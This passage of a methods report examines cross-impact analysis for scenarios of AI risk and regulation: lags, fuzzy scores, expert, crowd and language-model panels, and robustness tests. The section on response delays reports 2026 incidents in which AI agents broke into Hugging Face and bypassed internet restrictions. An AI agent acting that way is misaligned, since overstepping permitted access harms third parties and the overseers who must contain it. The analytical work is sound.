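| Possibility that the loop finishes | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Certainty that the loop finishes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

With single figures, the panel would report that the correction takes five years. The fuzzy version shows that the correction could well finish within five years, but that nobody should rely on this. The grades are not probabilities, so 0.5 doesn't mean that the loop finishes in half of all futures. The range also grows with each link, because the calculation allows all the delays to be at their longest together. For a chain of four or five influences, the answer may be too vague to use.

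Analysts who prefer ordinary numbers can repeat their calculations with the shortest and longest plausible lags. Suppose rules in the illustrative matrix affected capability, pressure and dependence after one year instead of two. At a one-year horizon, rules would then have an active sum of 4 and a passive sum of 0, against an average of 3.6, which would make them a driver instead of a buffering factor. A panel that can't decide between one year and two should report both results.

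### CIB over several periods

Another approach divides the future into periods instead of modelling individual lags. *How to deal with non-linear pathways towards energy futures* (Vögele, Poganietz and Mayer, 2019) argues that energy scenarios usually extend trends in a straight line, although the central variables changed a great deal in the past, and uses CIB to represent such changes. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (Zhao, 2023) explains this method, called *dynamic CIB*. Analysts find the consistent scenarios for the first period and check whether a factor has reached a threshold. If it has, they build a new matrix for the next period. The scenarios form a tree, and each path from the root to a tip is a possible course of events.

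Zhao objects that nobody knows in advance which thresholds the system will reach, so the experts may have to return repeatedly. He proposes that the experts fill in one matrix for each period at the start. For each period, the analyst then picks the consistent scenario with the greatest weight, the one that the most starting points lead to, and joins these scenarios into a chain. With the five illustrative factors and three periods, this would take 240 scores but only one round of consultation.

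The chain chooses each period's scenario without regard to the period before. Zhao acknowledges that a symmetric matrix can give an extremely good and an extremely bad scenario the same weight, so that the chain jumps from one to the other. The illustrative matrix has this defect, so the method would let AI disappear from hospitals in one period and return in the next. Zhao suggests giving extra weight to preferred states or letting experts vote. Either would break the tie, but the people who set the weights or vote would then decide the course of events.

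Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, carry the state of the system from one period to the next. At the start of each period, the program applies succession to the previous period's scenario. Their example covers Germany's energy transition from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps, with 15 factors of three states each. A language model simulated the expert panel that supplied the scores.

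A threshold rule can change the matrix during a run. For instance, when public acceptance is high and permitting is fast, fast permitting's support for a strong electricity grid rises by one point. Some factors are *cyclic*, which means that between periods they randomly stay in the same state or move one or two states, with fixed probabilities. Succession can't override these changes.

Cyclic factors control how long a state lasts, but they change at random rather than in response to other factors. In the pathway that the simulated stakeholders selected, policy stringency stays at medium until 2040 and becomes high in 2045 because of a random transition. A factor with a 0.8 probability of staying in its current state each period stays there for 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 periods on average, or 25 years. A model of AI risk that treated binding rules this way would omit the effect of incidents on legislation.

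Ross and Ross also attach a confidence code to every score. The program draws each score from a distribution around the panel's figure, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at the highest confidence and 1.5 at the lowest. It widens the distributions for later periods. This widening represents growing doubt about how strong an influence will be, but not about when it will arrive.

*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* adds a limit on the number of succession steps in each period, so a period can end unsettled, before every factor has reached its best-supported state. The *consistency margin* measures how far the result is from a consistent scenario. A factor's margin is the support for its present state minus the highest support for any other state, and the scenario's margin is the lowest of these values. In a version of the German example with one strong shock in 2030, an average of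 43 per cent of periods ended with a negative margin.

This partly answers the objection that CIB discards dangerous transitions. If only one factor can change per period, the illustrative succession path from earlier ends its first period with many incidents under lax rules, at a margin of −10. The dangerous state now appears in the results, although the step limit and the period length determine how long it lasts. The paper itself includes the caveat that "Dynamic CIB is not dynamics in the sense economists validate against data".

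### Giving each influence its own lag in CIB

None of these versions of CIB uses a separate lag for each influence, but the rule for impact balances is easy to extend. Let Lᵢⱼ be the lag from factor i to factor j. The support for state l of factor j in year t then depends on the states that the other factors had when their influences began:

θⱼ(l, t) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ(t − Lᵢⱼ), l)

Each year, every factor takes the state with the most support, or keeps its current state if there is a tie. Suppose all five illustrative factors have long been low when capability and competitive pressure jump to high in year 0. Dependence and incidents become high in year 1, rules become strict in year 3, and nothing changes after that. The two years of grave incidents under lax rules now follow from the lag the panel gave.

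Lags are even more useful when no scenario is consistent. In the earlier example with scores of −3 from rules to pressure and +1 from capability to pressure, ordinary CIB gave an eight-step cycle but not its length in years. With lags included and everything starting high, the cycle takes ten years. Incidents are high for five years and low for five. Rules follow the same pattern two years later, so they are lax for the first two years of each high-incident period and stay strict for two years after it ends.

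To start this calculation, the analyst needs to know the recent past as well as the present. With lags of up to three years, the illustrative system has 32³ = 32,768 possible recent histories, compared with 32 scenarios. *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain* (Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to consider all the possible evolutions of a CIB system together. In a Markov chain, what happens next depends only on the present state, so including lags would require defining each state as a three-year history, which is manageable for five factors but not for 15.

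### When delays get shorter

Lags can also change as the system does. A legislature that has dealt with one serious AI incident may have an agency and draft laws ready for the next, and developers may use better AI systems to build the following ones faster. The methods handle such changes very differently:

| Method | Uncertain lags | Lags that shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Sums by horizon | repeat with short and long lags | repeat with a second set of lags |
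| Fastest routes | repeat, since the fastest route may change | repeat with a second set of lags |
| Fuzzy delays | a range for each lag | a wider range, with no order in time |
| CIB over periods | random changes between periods | a new matrix after a threshold or for each period |
| CIB with individual lags | repeat with randomly drawn lags | a rule that changes a lag after a threshold |

A fuzzy delay of one to three years applies equally to the first response and the fifth, so the panel can't use it to express a belief that the first will be slow and later ones fast. CIB over several periods can express this, and *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* also lets a rule select a different matrix depending on the path so far. However, the length of the periods limits which changes in delay can affect the results. With five-year periods, a lag that falls from four years to two doesn't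 change the timing.

If incidents lead to rules after one year instead of two, the ten-year cycle shortens to eight years, and rules are lax for only the first year of each dangerous period. People face less harm, but the system still doesn't settle, which a government would miss if it judged the reform only by the speed of the response.

### Must the matrix give way to a simulation?

A government can use the lags to work out what can make a difference before a deadline, such as two years from now, without knowing the exact size of any influence. In the illustrative matrix, new rules can't directly reduce incidents within two years, however strict they are. They can do so only indirectly, through a weak influence on capability, which in turn has a weak influence on incidents. A simulation would add many assumptions and probably wouldn't change this conclusion.

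Sums by horizon can't show whether a delayed correction overshoots. In the delayed-correction example with k = 0.8, the swings shrink if the authorities' figures are one year old and grow if they are two years old. At any horizon of two years or more, both delays have passed, so an analyst would add up the same influences in both cases. The sums show that the correction has arrived, but the overshoot depends on how many more corrections the authorities order before they see the effect of the first.

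CIB with individual lags comes closer because it can reveal a cycle and its length. But with only two states, incidents are rated "high" at every peak, so the results can't show whether each peak is worse than the last. Adding a third or fourth state would help only if the panel could say how much harm each state represents, and the analysts would then be running a simulation with the matrix as its equations.

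The advocates of simulation are therefore right about overshoot, but a panel doesn't have to simulate the whole model. It can first add lags to its matrix (17 more numbers in the illustrative one) and look for balancing loops that are strong but slow. The loop between incidents and rules is an obvious candidate. Simulating that loop alone takes two strengths, two lags and a starting value for each factor, instead of the 39 numbers for the full model, so the experts can spend their time working out those few numbers.

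## Where the scores and delays for AI come from

Nobody has measured the strengths or lags in the loop between serious incidents and binding rules, so a panel has to judge them. Rankings, consistent scenarios and probabilities depend on similar judgements. The Cascade Institute names literature reviews, expert consultation and experienced estimation as possible sources of scores. Researchers disagree about how much precision such judgements can support, and some have begun to replace the usual expert panels with crowds or language models.

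### One cell scored in four ways

In the illustrative matrix, the cell from serious incidents to binding rules contains +3 (2). The +3 means "strong", but panel members may interpret that word differently. One may think that a serious incident usually leads to a law, and another that it rarely does, but that the law is then very strict. A written definition would prevent this misunderstanding and let others compare the score with later events. For example, +3 could mean that after a sharp rise in incidents, most major legislatures pass binding rules they would not otherwise have passed.

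An ordinal scale only ranks effects, so a score of +3 for incidents, against +1 each for capability and dependence, means only that incidents affect rules more strongly than either of the other two does.

Other analysts let experts answer in words and turn each word into a triangular fuzzy number, the same three-value form that panels can use for uncertain delays. In a case study by Villacorta, Masegosa and colleagues (2014), in *A new fuzzy linguistic approach to qualitative cross impact analysis*, "weak" is (1, 1, 2), "moderate" is (1, 2, 3) and "strong" is (2, 3, 3). With these numbers, the total influence on rules in the illustrative matrix is:

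(1, 1, 2) + (1, 1, 2) + (2, 3, 3) = (4, 5, 7)

The formula (a + 4b + c) / 6 turns each fuzzy number (a, b, c) back into a single number so that the factors can be ranked. "Strong" becomes 2.83, and the total becomes 5.17.

The confidence codes that Ross and Ross attach to scores can weaken scores at the ends of the scale, because the program keeps every random draw between −3 and +3. Suppose the panel gives +3 with the lowest confidence, so that the standard deviation is 1.5. With a normal distribution, half of the draws exceed 3. If the program sets these to 3, the average falls to 2.4, which weakens the influence even though the panel may only have meant that it was unsure.

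A panel can also leave the cell as a range, such as +1 to +3, and repeat the calculation for each value.

| Way of scoring | Entry for incidents to rules | Value used in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal score | +3 | 3 |
| Word as a fuzzy number | "strong" | (2, 3, 3), or 2.83 |
| Score with confidence | +3, lowest confidence | random draws that average about 2.4 |
| Range | +1 to +3 | 1, 2 and 3 in turn |

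Testing each score in the range shows whether the disagreement matters. With +1, +2 or +3 in this cell, CIB finds the same two consistent scenarios in the illustrative matrix, and all five factors stay in their groups. But the total influence of capability on competitive pressure, calculated over all chains as in EXIT, is +0.30 with a score of +1, +0.06 with +2 and −0.17 with +3. A panel can therefore leave the range as it is if it only wants consistent scenarios, but has to settle the score before it can tell whether more capable systems will intensify competition.

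### What fuzzy numbers change

Asan, Erhan Bozdag and Polat (2004), in *A fuzzy approach to qualitative cross impact analysis*, analysed the security appliances sector in four ways, recording influences as present or absent, as ordinary ratings, as words represented by fuzzy numbers, and as fuzzy ratings. The fuzzy versions gave different results from the ordinary ones. They reported that the fuzzy ratings identified hidden variables, and that the words helped them decide about variables that the other approaches left in doubt.

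A fuzzy ranking that differs from the ordinary one isn't necessarily better. In Villacorta and colleagues' case study of 50 factors in the future of rural France, the two rankings were almost the same. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's tau-b, was between 0.946 and 0.976, where 1 means an identical order. The clearest change near the top was factor 32's rise from fourth to second place in direct influence, overtaking factor 5. Villacorta and colleagues consider the fuzzy ranking more accurate because it accounts for how vague the experts' judgements are.

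There is a simpler explanation. Given the three fuzzy numbers they used, the published totals reveal how many influences of each strength the two factors have:

| | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Ordinary total | Fuzzy total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 5 | 11 | 7 | 8 | 49 | 49.50 |
| Factor 32 | 22 | 12 | 0 | 46 | 49.67 |

The conversion formula turns "weak" into 1.17, "moderate" into 2 and "strong" into 2.83. Factor 32 overtakes factor 5 because it has twice as many weak influences, and each of them now counts for more. Replacing the scores 1, 2 and 3 with these values would give the same ranking of direct influence without any fuzzy numbers. The experts' doubts don't affect the result, because every "weak" received the same fuzzy number, however sure the expert was. In the illustrative matrix, the same replacement leaves every factor in its group but breaks the tie between binding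 rules and competitive pressure, which now have active sums of 6.33 and 6.00.

Fuzzy numbers are useful only if their widths reflect what people think. Villacorta and colleagues let users adjust the widths but admit there is no standard way to do this. *Qualitative cross impact analysis using hesitant fuzzy sets* (2016) proposes a version for experts who are unsure how well a value fits. For most panels, a plain range with a written reason is easier to understand and dispute.

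### Ratings from 272 experts

The Delphi technique, which surveys experts in repeated anonymous rounds, is a natural way to fill a matrix. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to compare 24 AI risks. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 people completed the three rounds held between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts distributed 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more than 100 billion dollars.

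On average, the experts put the probability that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm at 16.6 per cent if governments and companies continued as before. Competitive dynamics resembles competitive pressure in the illustrative matrix. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts' averages agree with estimates from forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a loose check, because a platform estimate of 1.7 per cent would also count as agreement. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do.

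The experts rated each risk separately. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some risks interact, but the experts didn't score how strongly one risk affects another, which would have meant judging 552 ordered pairs. A panel also can't simply use the ratings as factor levels. The study defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes unsafe releases more likely, so the 16.6 per cent already includes harm from accidents that the race causes. A panel that used this figure for competitive pressure and then added an influence from pressure to incidents would count that harm twice.

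The study's second scenario, in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, comes closest to showing a directed influence. There the probability of catastrophe fell to 7 per cent for competitive dynamics, and from 21 to 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. This supports a negative score for the influence of binding rules on serious incidents. But the efforts could include voluntary measures as well as laws, and Saeri and colleagues admit that experts may have imagined different policies. Race pressures also appear in several of the experts' written comments as a cause of the most severe risks, and a panel could collect such remarks as candidates for its matrix.

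A Delphi panel could also score the influences directly. *Scenario construction via Delphi and cross-impact analysis* (2011) combines the two methods because Delphi studies deal poorly with events that depend on one another. In the first round, each expert would give a score, a lag and a reason for every cell. In later rounds, the organisers would show the experts the spread of answers and ask mainly about the cells where they still disagreed.

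### A matrix from a crowd

In *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026) used the social network X to find experts for a study of renewable energy adoption. They took 36 factors from 81 published articles and used ADVIAN to reduce them to seven, each with a low and a high state. They then recruited volunteers for an online survey through a post on X. In two weeks, 31 people qualified as experts, and 14 of them finished the survey.

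Each respondent had to judge 168 influences between states on a scale from −2 to +2. Thompson and colleagues suspect that the survey's length and difficulty drove the others away. People could qualify with, for example, five years of experience or one published article. Since the survey was anonymous, outsiders can't check these qualifications.

For every cell, the researchers used the median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order. The median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but it can also hide a serious split. Suppose eight of 14 people say that incidents strongly promote strict rules (+2), while six say that incidents strongly hinder them (−2), perhaps because the public loses faith in regulation. The median is +2, the same as if all 14 had answered +2. For some of their ratings, Saeri and colleagues report consensus only if at least 90 per cent of answers lie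 within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent lie exactly on it. In this example both figures are 57 per cent, so they would not report consensus.

The crowd's matrix had the same two consistent scenarios as the illustrative matrix, one with every factor high and one with every factor low. Thompson and colleagues call these extreme scenarios a possible limitation of their results. They had to relax the consistency rule to obtain a third, mixed scenario.

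Their work also shows how to take scores from published research. To choose the seven factors, they used statistical coefficients from earlier surveys as measures of influence. When studies disagreed, they used the largest coefficient, which tends to exaggerate influences that many people have studied. They warn that this step would be difficult in emerging fields with few publications. A panel scoring the influence of AI incidents on legislation would probably find very few coefficients.

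### A panel inside a language model

Ross and Ross used a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, instead of consulting people. The model played five experts on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. Ross and Ross instructed it to have the experts argue, challenge one another and avoid agreeing too quickly. For each item, the experts had to state their positions and then agree on one answer with a reason. The model worked through the matrix in batches because the whole discussion would have been too long for it to process at once.

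The best argument for this approach is that it saves work. Fifteen factors with three states each need 1,890 scores, and Ross and Ross also wanted a confidence code for each score. A human panel that spent one minute on each score would need more than 31 hours. Ross and Ross say their method can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months. It also leaves a record of the model's reasoning, in transcripts of more than 250,000 words, whereas many human panels leave little record of who disagreed and why.

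Some of that reasoning is quite good. For example, the simulated panel judged that poor results on emissions tighten climate policy more than good results relax it. A similar asymmetry is plausible for AI, where rules may stay strict after incidents decline. Mirrored scores can't represent this asymmetry. However, policy was one of the cyclic factors, which change at random, so the panel's judgement seems to have had no effect on when policy changed.

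One model plays all five experts, so they share its gaps and mistakes. Their disagreements come from the instructions, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people who studied the question separately. Ross and Ross mention that different AI models could play the different experts, which would help if those models were trained on different material. AI risk also raises a conflict of interest, because the model would be judging rules that constrain the company that built it.

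| | Saeri and colleagues | Thompson and colleagues | Ross and Ross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 272 experts | 14 volunteers | one language model in five roles |
| Subject | 24 AI risks | renewable energy | Germany's energy transition |
| Scores between states | none | 168 | 1,890 |
| Comparison with other experts | loose, with forecasting platforms | none | none |

The paper by Ross and Ross has not been peer reviewed. They call the approach an alternative or a supplement to ordinary scenario building, but without a comparison of the two, only "supplement" is justified. A model could sensibly draft the matrix and list reasons for each score, and human experts could then correct it. The experts should score a sample of cells before they see the draft, so the organisers can tell whether it influenced them.

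### The stages of a delay

Panels have better evidence for lags than for strengths because many events have dates. A lag from incidents to rules has four stages: detecting an incident and its cause, deciding to respond, enacting the response, and putting it into effect.

The events of 2026 give some idea of how long each stage can take. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls and outside audits. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*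 (2026), deadlines followed in December, and the companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

Legislation takes longer. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that the European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass. Illinois's AI law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026, but its audits don't begin until 2028.

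| Stage | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | start of the breach to OpenAI's finding | 9 days |
| Decide | OpenAI's finding to the announcement of the pause | 29 days |
| Decide | OpenAI's finding to the accord | 71 days |
| Enact | passage of the EU's AI Act | over 3 years |
| Take effect | accord to the deadline for hiring auditors | 93 days |
| Take effect | signature of SB 315 to its first audits | at least 17 months |

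The accord's short delays do not belong in the cell from incidents to binding rules. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the agreement imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. A panel that considers such promises important could add voluntary safeguards as a sixth factor, with a short lag and perhaps a low score. The deadlines are only plans, so the real delay may be longer.

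Training pauses belong in a different cell, the effect of incidents on capability, which is zero in the illustrative matrix. The August pause lasted two weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September and resumed on 1 October. Zero is a reasonable approximation for such short interruptions when each step is a year, but with monthly steps a panel could enter a negative score that fades over time.

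If a legislature took as long as the EU to pass a law and as long as Illinois to start its audits, those two slow stages alone would take more than four years. The illustrative matrix gives binding rules a lag of two years. In the earlier calculation with individual lags, raising that lag to four years would extend the period of grave incidents under lax rules from two years to four.

The panel also has to decide when rules count as strict. If they become strict when the law passes, the time between its passage and the start of audits is part of the lags from rules to other factors. If they become strict when the audits start, that time is part of the lag from incidents to rules. Counting it in both makes the balancing loop at least 17 months too slow.

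Governments can sometimes skip the slowest stage, passing a new law, by enforcing existing ones. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an investigation of AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and a federal task force that is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. Investigations and decisions still take time, so enforcement has its own delay, and using a single lag for "rules" hides the difference between that delay and the time needed to pass a law.

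### After the incident or because of it?

The dates give the order of events, but a policy change can follow an incident without being caused by it. On 27 July, two weeks after the breach ended, the EU's postponement of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems came into force. According to the National Law Review, these duties now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. The breach didn't cause the postponement, since the EU can hardly have drafted and passed it in two weeks. Inferring influence from dates alone would therefore lead to the false conclusion that incidents weaken rules within two weeks.

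The FTC investigation is harder to judge. Baker Botts says that pressure from federal agencies intensified after a series of breaches, especially the one in July, but Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. If so, the disclosure can't have started the investigation, though it may have widened it or made it more urgent.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the president had already ordered a voluntary system for examining advanced models in June, before the accord, apparently because of their cybersecurity risks. The July breach may have brought the accord forward, changed its content or made no difference. The scores and lags would differ in each case, even though the dates are the same.

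Before entering a lag, a panel should therefore look for drafts and announcements from before the incident. It should also ask what the government would probably have done without the incident. If a law was already coming and the incident only brought it forward by six months, the incident changed the law's timing but not its strictness.

### Incidents without a response

People who measure the delay between an incident and a law usually start from the law and look back for the incident that prompted it, so they miss incidents that led to no law. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, but only the Hugging Face breach appears in most accounts of the government's response.

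Searching from laws back to incidents can make a lag look too short, because it misses incidents that led to no law. Suppose ten grave incidents happened at least three years ago. Four led to binding rules, after one, two, two and three years, and the other six have led to none so far. The search would find only the first four, whose average lag is two years. It would be more accurate to record that four in ten incidents led to rules within three years. The panel should also lower the strength of the influence to account for incidents that never lead to rules, since a longer lag would not capture them.

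On the other hand, counting all six incidents as failures could make the influence look too weak, because some may lead to rules later. Recent incidents are especially uncertain because legislators have had little time to respond.

### Lags that change after a shock

A first incident can make later responses faster. After the July breach, 38 days passed before OpenAI announced a pause in training. On September 20, an agent bypassed internet restrictions, and by September 25 OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models. A panel might conclude that the lag had fallen from over a month to less than a week.

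The evidence is weaker than it looks. The August date is when the pause was announced, and the pause may have started earlier. The Associated Press linked the September pause to incidents during the summer, not to the one on 20 September. If that link is right, the response took much longer than five days. Two cases from one company also can't show how quickly other companies, let alone legislatures, will learn. The EU's postponement shows that lags can also lengthen.

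Experts should estimate the response delay after a first serious incident separately from the delay after later ones. They should also name the preparations that would make later responses faster, so that others can check whether they are in place.

### How quickly capability spreads

Some technical lags can be calculated from measured trends. The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that each year algorithms become about three times more efficient and the computing power used for training grows by a factor of four to five.

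Suppose a smaller developer has a tenth of the leader's computing power. If only algorithms improve, the time until it can match what the leader does today is:

ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years

If the smaller developer's computing power also grows at the general rate, the two trends together multiply its effective resources by 12 to 15 each year, and it needs only 10 to 11 months. Both results depend on the smaller developer having access to the new algorithms and on computing power being the main obstacle. The estimate for algorithms dates from March 2024, so a panel should repeat the calculation with the latest figures. It could also measure the lag directly by counting the months from the release of a leading closed model to the release of the first freely downloadable model that matches its test results.

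In the illustrative matrix, higher capability raises incidents within the same year. That makes sense for failures of the most advanced systems, but misuse by people with fewer resources may not increase until one or two years later, when cheaper systems reach the same capability. A panel could split the influence into immediate and delayed parts and score each separately.

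## How to test a matrix and its scenarios

A panel can choose every score and lag with care and still describe AI badly. Unlike a forecast of next month's inflation, a matrix about catastrophes is hard to check against outcomes, because the events it describes may never happen. Analysts can still check whether experts agree with one another and give the same scores when asked again, whether the result survives small changes, whether the method recovers a system whose influences are already known, and whether a matrix built from past information matches what followed.

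Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller distinguish the internal validity of futures research (a well-organised process) from its external validity (a good map of possible futures). A panel can achieve one without the other. For example, five experts who have read the same reports may agree on every score and all be wrong.

### Do experts agree and repeat their scores?

To test agreement, the organisers give two panels the same factors and written definitions, keep the panels apart, and compare the matrices. To test repeatability, they ask the same people again some months later, with the cells in a different order. A suitable statistic for both is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

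κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of identical scores and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two panels give the same score in 14 of 20 cells, and chance would produce six matches, κ = (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.57. A weighted version counts a 2 from one panel and a 3 from the other as partial agreement.

Cross-impact studies rarely compare estimates that experts made independently. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the COVID-19 Emergency Outbreak Prevention and Control*, three experts from public bodies in China estimated the probabilities of 17 events and 175 conditional probabilities. They worked in three rounds, and after the first they could compare their own estimates with the others'. This is a sensible way to reach a joint answer, but agreement reached after seeing the others' estimates doesn't show what each expert would have estimated alone.

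Studies outside cross-impact analysis show how much agreement among experts can vary. Many measure it with Kendall's W, which is 0 when experts' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. In *Biomimetic Material Selection for Therapeutic Microneedles*, seven specialists independently compared materials and selection criteria in pairs, and W was 0.82. In *Developing a competency framework for operating room nurse specialist training instructors*, W was only 0.157 in the first round and 0.112 in the second, although both values were statistically significant. Significance means only that the experts weren't ranking at random. The test statistic is m(n − 1)W for m experts and n items, so even slight agreement is statistically significant if there are enough experts or items. A cross-impact panel should therefore report W as well as its significance.

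People also change their own answers. *The construction of Chinese indicator system on public health field investigation* compared one panel's ratings from two rounds. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, kappa ranged from 37.5 to 77.5 for how necessary an indicator was, and from 35 to 61.25 for how feasible it was. Panelists may change a rating because they heard a better argument between rounds, so a test of repeatability should leave out feedback. A language model can repeat the scoring hundreds of times at little cost, but this measures only the model's consistency.

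The organisers should compare the panels' results as well as the scores in their matrices. Two panels can find the same consistent scenarios even if they disagree about many scores, and a disagreement about a single score can lead them to give a government opposite advice.

### What one point can change

Suppose a second panel accepts the illustrative matrix except for one cell, because it thinks binding rules reduce competitive pressure weakly (1) instead of moderately (2). The active sum of rules falls from 6 to 5, their passive sum remains 5, and the average falls from 5.6 to 5.4. Both sums are now below the average, which makes rules a buffering factor. Instead of telling a legislature that rules are one of three drivers, as the first panel would have, the second would tell it to focus on other factors.

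An analyst can find out whether this cell is unusual by changing each score by one point, one score at a time. If the empty cells stay empty, the illustrative matrix allows 31 changes, because the analyst can lower all 17 scores and raise the 14 below the maximum of 3. At least one factor changes group in 17 of the 31 cases.

The consistent scenarios are more stable. CIB finds two in the illustrative matrix, and no single one-point change removes either, though three of the changes leave the two states of competitive pressure tied.

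### Changing scores and lags together

Panels are probably wrong about more than one cell, so a random-perturbation test changes all the scores and lags at once, recalculates the groups, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is the share of runs in which each factor stays in its original group.

For the illustrative matrix, suppose that each score has a one-half chance of staying the same, a one-quarter chance of rising by a point and a one-quarter chance of falling by a point. A 3 may become a 4, since cutting it off at 3 would lower the average. Each lag changes by a year with the same chances, and an influence counts only if it arrives within a three-year horizon. With changes this simple, we can calculate the shares exactly instead of estimating them from random runs:

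| Factor | Original group | Keeps it, one score changed | Keeps it, all scores vary | Keeps it, scores and lags vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | driver | 94% | 59% | 50% |
| P | driver | 81% | 44% | 42% |
| D | dependent | 87% | 58% | 69% |
| I | dependent | 87% | 57% | 38% |
| R | driver | 81% | 44% | 42% |

When everything varies, binding rules and competitive pressure are drivers in fewer than half of the runs. Varying the lags has very different effects on different factors. Two of the strongest influences on serious incidents, from dependence and from rules, take three years to act. If either takes a year longer, it falls outside the time horizon, and incidents often no longer receive more influence than average. Dependence stays in its group more often than before, because its slow influences are the ones on incidents and rules, and without them its active sum is even lower.

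Statements about only one of the two sums are more robust. With all scores varying and the lags fixed, incidents exert less influence than average in 94 per cent of runs. Capability exerts more than average in 85 per cent, and dependence receives more than average in 85 per cent. Competitive pressure receives less than average in 67 per cent. A panel could report the first three findings with some confidence and drop the labels "driver" and "dependent".

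These percentages depend on the errors the analyst assumes. The test treats errors as independent, so it lowers all four influences of binding rules together in only one run in 256. If the whole panel overestimates what laws can do, all four scores will be too high, and the result will look more reliable than it is. Analysts can check for this by lowering a whole row of scores at once.

The size of the assumed errors matters just as much. Ross and Ross measure a scenario's robustness by the share of runs in which it stays consistent after random changes to the matrix. We can apply their measure to the illustrative scenario in which all five factors are high by adding normally distributed errors to all 80 scores between states. The scenario stays consistent in 99 per cent of runs when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the size of Ross and Ross's random shocks, and in 47 per cent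 when it is 1.5, their figure for a score given with the lowest confidence. A robustness figure means little unless the analyst states the size of the errors and gives a reason for it. Disagreement between separate panels would be a good reason, since it shows how far judgements differ.

### Adding shocks to CIB

*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* goes further and disturbs a matrix while the scenario develops. It uses the German energy matrix from Ross and Ross. A *structural shock* randomly changes the cross-impact scores for one period. A *dynamic shock* changes the impact balances, the totals that decide which state each factor takes, and part of it carries over:

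ηₜ = ρηₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here ηₜ is the disturbance in period t, uₜ is its new random part, and ρ is the share that persists. With ρ = 0.65, 42 per cent of a disturbance remains after two periods, and with ρ = 0.20 only 4 per cent does.

The study compares four types of run, with 500 runs of each:

| Type of run | What varies |
|---|---|
| One-off shock | structural shocks, with a standard deviation 4.5 times larger in 2030 |
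| Extremes | three versions of the matrix, each with its own size of structural shock |
| Uncertain matrix | new scores drawn in every period, plus both kinds of shock |
| Background shocks | both kinds of shock around one central matrix |

In all four types, the share of runs in line with net zero rises sharply in 2030. The share with high emissions stays at or near zero in most types. High emissions appear as a final outcome mainly when the matrix itself is uncertain, in 2.8 per cent of those runs.

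An analyst who used only the central scores would almost never see a future with high emissions, even though one is possible given the experts' own uncertainty about those scores. For AI, the same procedure could reveal a dangerous scenario that analysts would miss if they used only a panel's best guesses.

The results don't show that Germany's path to net zero is robust. Every run starts with all factors in their middle state, and the central matrix has one dominant stable scenario, which is in line with net zero. The four types agree partly because of these two features. The "moderate" and "stress" matrices in the extreme runs are scaled copies of the central one, so no expert judged how influences would differ under harsher conditions. The shock sizes also change with the matrix, so a reader can't tell which change caused a different result.

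The figure of 2.8 per cent represents 14 of 500 runs, not the probability of high emissions. A 99 per cent interval of the kind the study uses extends from about 1.4 to 5.4 per cent. That interval shows how much the figure might change with more runs of the same model, not how far the model is from reality. The uncertainty in the scores also grows very quickly. By 2050, the study multiplies each standard deviation by six, whereas Ross and Ross multiplied it by 1.5. A score of 0 with the lowest confidence would then have a standard deviation of 9 on a scale from −3 to +3, and about three-quarters of its draws would land on one end or the other. A slower increase might well make the unexpected outcome rarer. The paper includes no full sensitivity analysis and doesn't claim that the results would hold under other settings.

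The shocks also act only on factors and influences already in the matrix. If an AI panel forgot to list military use, random variation would not add it.

### Recovering a system with known influences

Simulations allow a stricter test, because their builders know the true influences. One team builds a model with feedback and delays. A second team, given only a description of the model or some of its output, fills in a matrix and predicts what certain interventions would do. The first team then runs the model to check the predictions. Suitable statistics are the share of true influences that the second team found, the share of its entries that are correct, and the share of interventions whose effects it predicted correctly. If the model has 12 influences and the second team enters 15, of which nine are correct, it has found 75 per cent of the true influences, and 60 per cent of its entries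 are correct.

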